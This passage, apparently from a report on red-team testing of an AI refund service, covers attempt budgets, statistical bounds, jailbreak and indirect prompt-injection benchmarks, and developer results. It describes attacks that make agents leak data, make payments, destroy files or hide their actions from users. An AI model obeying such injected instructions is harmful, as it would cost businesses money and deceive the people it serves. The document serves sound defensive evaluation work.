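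A reasonable minimum for the automated attacker is 100 attempts. The service allows three messages per order, so a customer would need 34 orders to make that many. If she buys two-euro spoons, she spends 68 euros, which is worthwhile if it gets her a 180-euro coffee machine for nothing. A limit of 10 attempts would therefore be too low for the test. Engineers should lift the request limits in the test copy, or they will measure those limits instead of the defences behind them. They should test the request limits separately, including with simultaneous requests from many accounts when the daily cap is almost full.

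Testing 59 scenarios with 100 attempts each takes 5,900 runs. At four seconds per run, that is about six and a half hours one at a time, or about ten minutes if the server handles 40 at once. The time the attacker's model takes to write its texts is additional.

### What 300 failed attempts prove

Suppose the retailer sends 300 attacks from a fixed list, each against a randomly chosen request, and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance p of success, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n, as before. The usual upper bound, with 95% confidence, is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

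(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. A service could therefore pass the test without a single breach and still be more likely than not to be breached by this attacker.

| Failed attempts, with no success | Upper bound per attempt | Chance of a breach in 100 attempts at that rate |
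|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

The retailer needs about 5,840 attempts without a success to get the last column down to 5%. Even then, the result covers only attacks like the ones on the list.

### Why scenarios count and attempts don't

That table assumes independent trials, but an adaptive attacker's attempts are not independent. The attacker's hundredth attempt on a scenario builds on the previous 99, and all of them face the same order, evidence and goal. If 5,900 such attempts fail, the formula for independent trials gives a bound of 0.05% per attempt, but the test has covered only 59 situations.

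The unit should therefore be the scenario, meaning one customer, one order, one set of evidence and one goal for the attacker. Each scenario is recorded only as having broken within 100 attempts or not. The same formula then applies, with n as the number of scenarios. If none of 59 breaks, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/59), or about 5%, so up to one in twenty scenarios of this kind could still break under this attacker and budget.

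More attempts on the same 59 scenarios make the test harder to pass, but don't lower the 5%. For that, the retailer needs more scenarios, and a bound of 1% takes 299 without a single break. One or two breaks raise the bound considerably:

| Broken, out of 59 | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 10.3% |

The calculation assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of what the service handles. Fifty-nine complaints about cracked kettle lids are closer to one scenario than to 59, so the scenarios should differ in product, evidence and attacker's goal. The calculation also assumes that the software detects every breach. If it detects only 80% of them, a bound of 5% becomes about 6%.

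A real attacker can choose her scenarios rather than draw them at random, because she decides which product to buy and what to complain about. If 5% of scenarios are vulnerable and she tries 20 unrelated ones, with 100 attempts on each, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one that breaks. The retailer should therefore repair every broken scenario, even if the average result is good.

### What to report beside a success rate

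An attack's success rate means little without the number of attempts. The protocol that He and colleagues published in August 2026 gives every attack the same budget of target calls. A target call is one response generated by the model under attack, so an API request that returns five responses counts as five calls. The protocol reports the success rate within the budget and the average number of target calls per case. It separately counts the calls an attacker makes to its own model.

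He et al. compared 11 jailbreak methods this way, and the ranking depended on how many calls were allowed. On a small Llama model, a guided search called TAP succeeded in 60.5% of cases within five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, which keeps resending random variations of a request. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded in 96.0% of cases and TAP in 91.5%. Another method, ReNeLLM, averaged 98.7% across five models with only 3.9 calls to the target per case, but it used its own model to rewrite its texts many times before sending them.

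Target calls matter more to the retailer than the attacker's total effort, because its gateway can count and limit those calls but can't control what an attacker does on her own machine. These attacks were jailbreaks, not injections, but target calls can be counted the same way for both.

Suppose the retailer's test breaks four of 59 scenarios, with the first successes at attempts 2, 5, 30 and 80. The success rate within 100 attempts is 6.8%, and the average number of calls is 95, mostly because the other 55 scenarios used all 100 attempts. The four attempt numbers are more useful than either figure. If the retailer allows three messages per order, only the success at attempt 2 could happen on a single order.

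Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a single score that takes account of repetition. Each additional call gives the defender another chance to notice the attack, so a late success counts for less than an early one. For each case, the score is:

max(0, S − c × (K/N)²)

S is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed, K is the number of calls after the first, and N is the maximum value of K. The constant c sets the penalty, and Menon and Cheng use 0.2. With a budget of 100 attempts, a success on the first counts as 1, on the fiftieth as 0.95 and on the last as 0.8. The cost-aware success rate is the average over all cases. For the four breaks above, it is 6.5% instead of 6.8%.

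This score depends heavily on how an experiment is run. In the published results for the attack method PAIR, the formula lowered the success rates on three models from 17% to 13.6%, 31% to 24.8% and 60% to 48%. Each rate fell by exactly a fifth, the largest reduction the formula allows. PAIR used all 20 of its rounds every time, so every success received the full penalty, and the scores don't show how early it could have succeeded.

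Menon and Cheng recommend reporting both the score and the ordinary success rate. The penalty is arbitrary, they didn't test any detection system, and a refund obtained at attempt 80 costs as much as one obtained at attempt 2. The retailer can measure detection directly by leaving its alerts on in the copy and noting when they fire. If an alert would have led staff to suspend the account by attempt 12 in every scenario, the successes at attempts 30 and 80 would not have happened.

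### Repairing and testing again

A repair should remove the cause of a breach. If an injection leaked data through a free-text notes field, deleting the field is better than adding the injection's wording to a filter, because other wordings could still leak data through the field.

For a team deciding what to fix, a list of distinct vulnerabilities is more useful than the success rate, which can be a poor guide to which repairs are working. *ASPIRE* (2026) describes an attack system that reports each unique vulnerability once. Damianakis and Psounis summarise its results, in which each distinct combination of consequence, method and environment counts as one vulnerability. A search that only refined successful attacks succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 vulnerabilities, while one that only tried new ideas succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81. The filter PIGuard lowered the success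 rate more than two other defences did, but removed only 12.5% of the vulnerabilities.

Replaying old attacks after a repair is necessary, but it is a weak test. Damianakis and Psounis took 351 injections that had worked on an undefended agent and sent each one again, unchanged, with a defence in place. Progent let 7.7% through, and two similar systems let through 2.6% and 8.3%. These figures are minimums because the attacker had no chance to adapt. The defences also lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points, so every retest should include honest claims as well as hostile ones.

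The improvement may also be luck. If the attacker succeeds in four of 59 scenarios before a repair and in none afterwards, four results have changed, all for the better. Even if the repair did nothing and each change was equally likely to go either way, this would happen one time in 16. Repeating the run a few times is an easy way to check.

Engineers who have studied the broken scenarios may also fix only those. The usual protection is to hold some scenarios back. *Agent Against Agent* (2026), the paper on the attack program PIMiner, used 20 of a benchmark's 41 scenarios for training and the other 21 for testing. The split affected the ranking in Damianakis and Psounis's comparison, where PIMiner broke 16 of the 41 scenarios and AutoPI 14, but AutoPI led by 10 to 9 on the 21 that PIMiner hadn't trained on. To quote the 5% bound after its repairs, the retailer needs 59 scenarios that its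 engineers haven't seen.

Testing continues after a clean run. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that injection isn't a problem a company solves once before moving on. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously runs a set of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of its models.

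### How the IPI Arena benchmark works

Many published injection results draw on IPI Arena, a recurring public competition in indirect prompt injection. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan built the competition with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It ran in late 2025 and several times in 2026, most recently in August. Participants try to make agents leak private data, destroy files, compromise systems or make unintended payments.

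The organisers turned submissions from the competition into a benchmark. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes 2,679 successful attacks on 41 scenarios, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. Anyone can download the scenarios and the scoring software. The organisers withhold the attack texts, apart from some that worked on open-weight models, but will run the full benchmark on request. They also give each participating developer the complete attack data for its own models, so developers may have trained later models on attacks from the same competition.

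Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involve ordinary tools, 15 involve coding and eight involve operating a computer. Each starts partway through a conversation and gives the agent a single turn. A language model simulates the tools. A scenario has up to four criteria, such as whether the agent made the harmful tool call and whether it hid this from the user, and it counts as broken only if the attack meets all of them.

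These rules suit an assistant whose user is the victim. They fit the refund service less well, because there a dishonest customer is the attacker and has no need for the refund to be hidden from her. The benchmark scores an attack as a failure if the agent openly mentions what it did, but the customer could still get everything she wanted. The benchmark also has only 41 scenarios. If a model resisted the attacks in all of them, the upper bound would still be 7%, even for a service whose work resembled the scenarios.

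### What Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish

All three developers use this benchmark, according to Damianakis and Psounis. Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from the competition. Both also run adaptive attackers, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 explains why: "Fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security".

| Developer and model | Attacker | Scenarios | Attempts allowed | Scenarios broken |
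|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | Replayed attacks | 37 | 15 | 1.0% on average |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Adaptive, coding tasks | 40 | 200 | 67.5% |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Sixteen cooperating agents | 100 | 150 | 13% |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Sixteen cooperating agents | 100 | 320 | 34% |

Readers can't use the table to rank the models because the attackers, goals and budgets all differ. Anthropic's two rows show how much results can differ between a replay and an adaptive test, although the rows also cover different models and tasks. OpenAI's main claim for GPT-5.6 Sol is that it failed one-sixth as often as an older model. A buyer can't convert that ratio into a chance of a breach without the older model's failure rate and the number of attempts.

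The result depends on the attacker, even when the budget stays the same. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios against the general adaptive attacker, 36% against the one that only faked turns, and 34% against the sixteen cooperating agents. Damianakis and Psounis take the first two figures from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A buyer who saw only the first figure would think the model much safer than a buyer who saw only one of the others. Google's launch announcement, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, gives no figure. It credits the new models with "a significant leap in prompt injection robustness" as measured by Gray Swan.

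### Why a good model score does not certify the service

A model's developers test it with their own instructions, tools and data. The retailer adds a refund policy, a payment tool and text from customers, sellers and couriers, and a weakness may appear only in that combination. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic found one such weakness during training: after it taught a model to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to obey instructions in text that a user had pasted. A high score on tool results would not have revealed this weakness, which matters to the retailer because customers often paste a courier's email into a complaint.

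Success rates can also depend on whether an attack is made in one message or spread over several. In Cisco (2026), the two rates differed by up to 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, and by 35 points in the opposite direction for Amazon's Nova Lite. If customers can dispute a refusal, the model's single-message results are a poor guide to what they can achieve.

New tests also keep finding weaknesses in models that did well on old ones. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor, which sells AI security and so has an interest in the result, describes it as the only known benchmark to have broken Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, a buyer who relied on the other benchmarks would have had no warning.

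Many failures of a service have nothing to do with the model, such as an exposed port, an old version of Ollama or ten copies of the payment code that each apply their own daily cap. A service can also be safe enough even if its model scores poorly. A persistent attacker will probably manage to manipulate the retailer's open-weight model, but the company may still be able to accept the loss if the payment code fixes the order, amount and destination, and the cap works.

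### Evidence an assessor should ask for

An assessor, such as an auditor, insurer or business customer, can judge most of this from documents and a few demonstrations. The maximum daily loss comes first because it doesn't depend on which attacker the testers chose.

| Evidence | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|
| The most that the service can pay or give away in a day if the model obeys an attacker | The figure relies on the model or a filter to refuse |
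| An outside scan of every public address, and a list of all keys that can call a model | It is older than the latest deployment |
| Digests of the model, images, system prompt and payment code that the testers used | They don't match what is running now |
| Forbidden outcomes, with a software check for each | Testers judged only the model's replies |
| A trial with protections switched off, in which the attack succeeded and the checks noticed | Nobody ran one |
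| A description of the attacker, what it knew and where it could place text | It used only a published list, or attacked only through customer messages |
| The attempt budget, and the number of attempts lost to errors | The success rate has no budget beside it |
| The number of scenarios and how the testers chose them | The report counts attempts instead, or the scenarios are near-copies |
| The attempt at which each scenario first broke, and at which the first alert fired | Only an average is available |
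| The share of honest claims that the service still settled correctly | The test contained no honest claims |
| Results after repairs, on scenarios that the engineers hadn't seen | The team only replayed its old attacks |
| The share of planted errors that human approvers caught | The company counts approvals but not mistakes |
| A timed exercise in suspending the refund tool | The employee on night duty needs a manager's permission |
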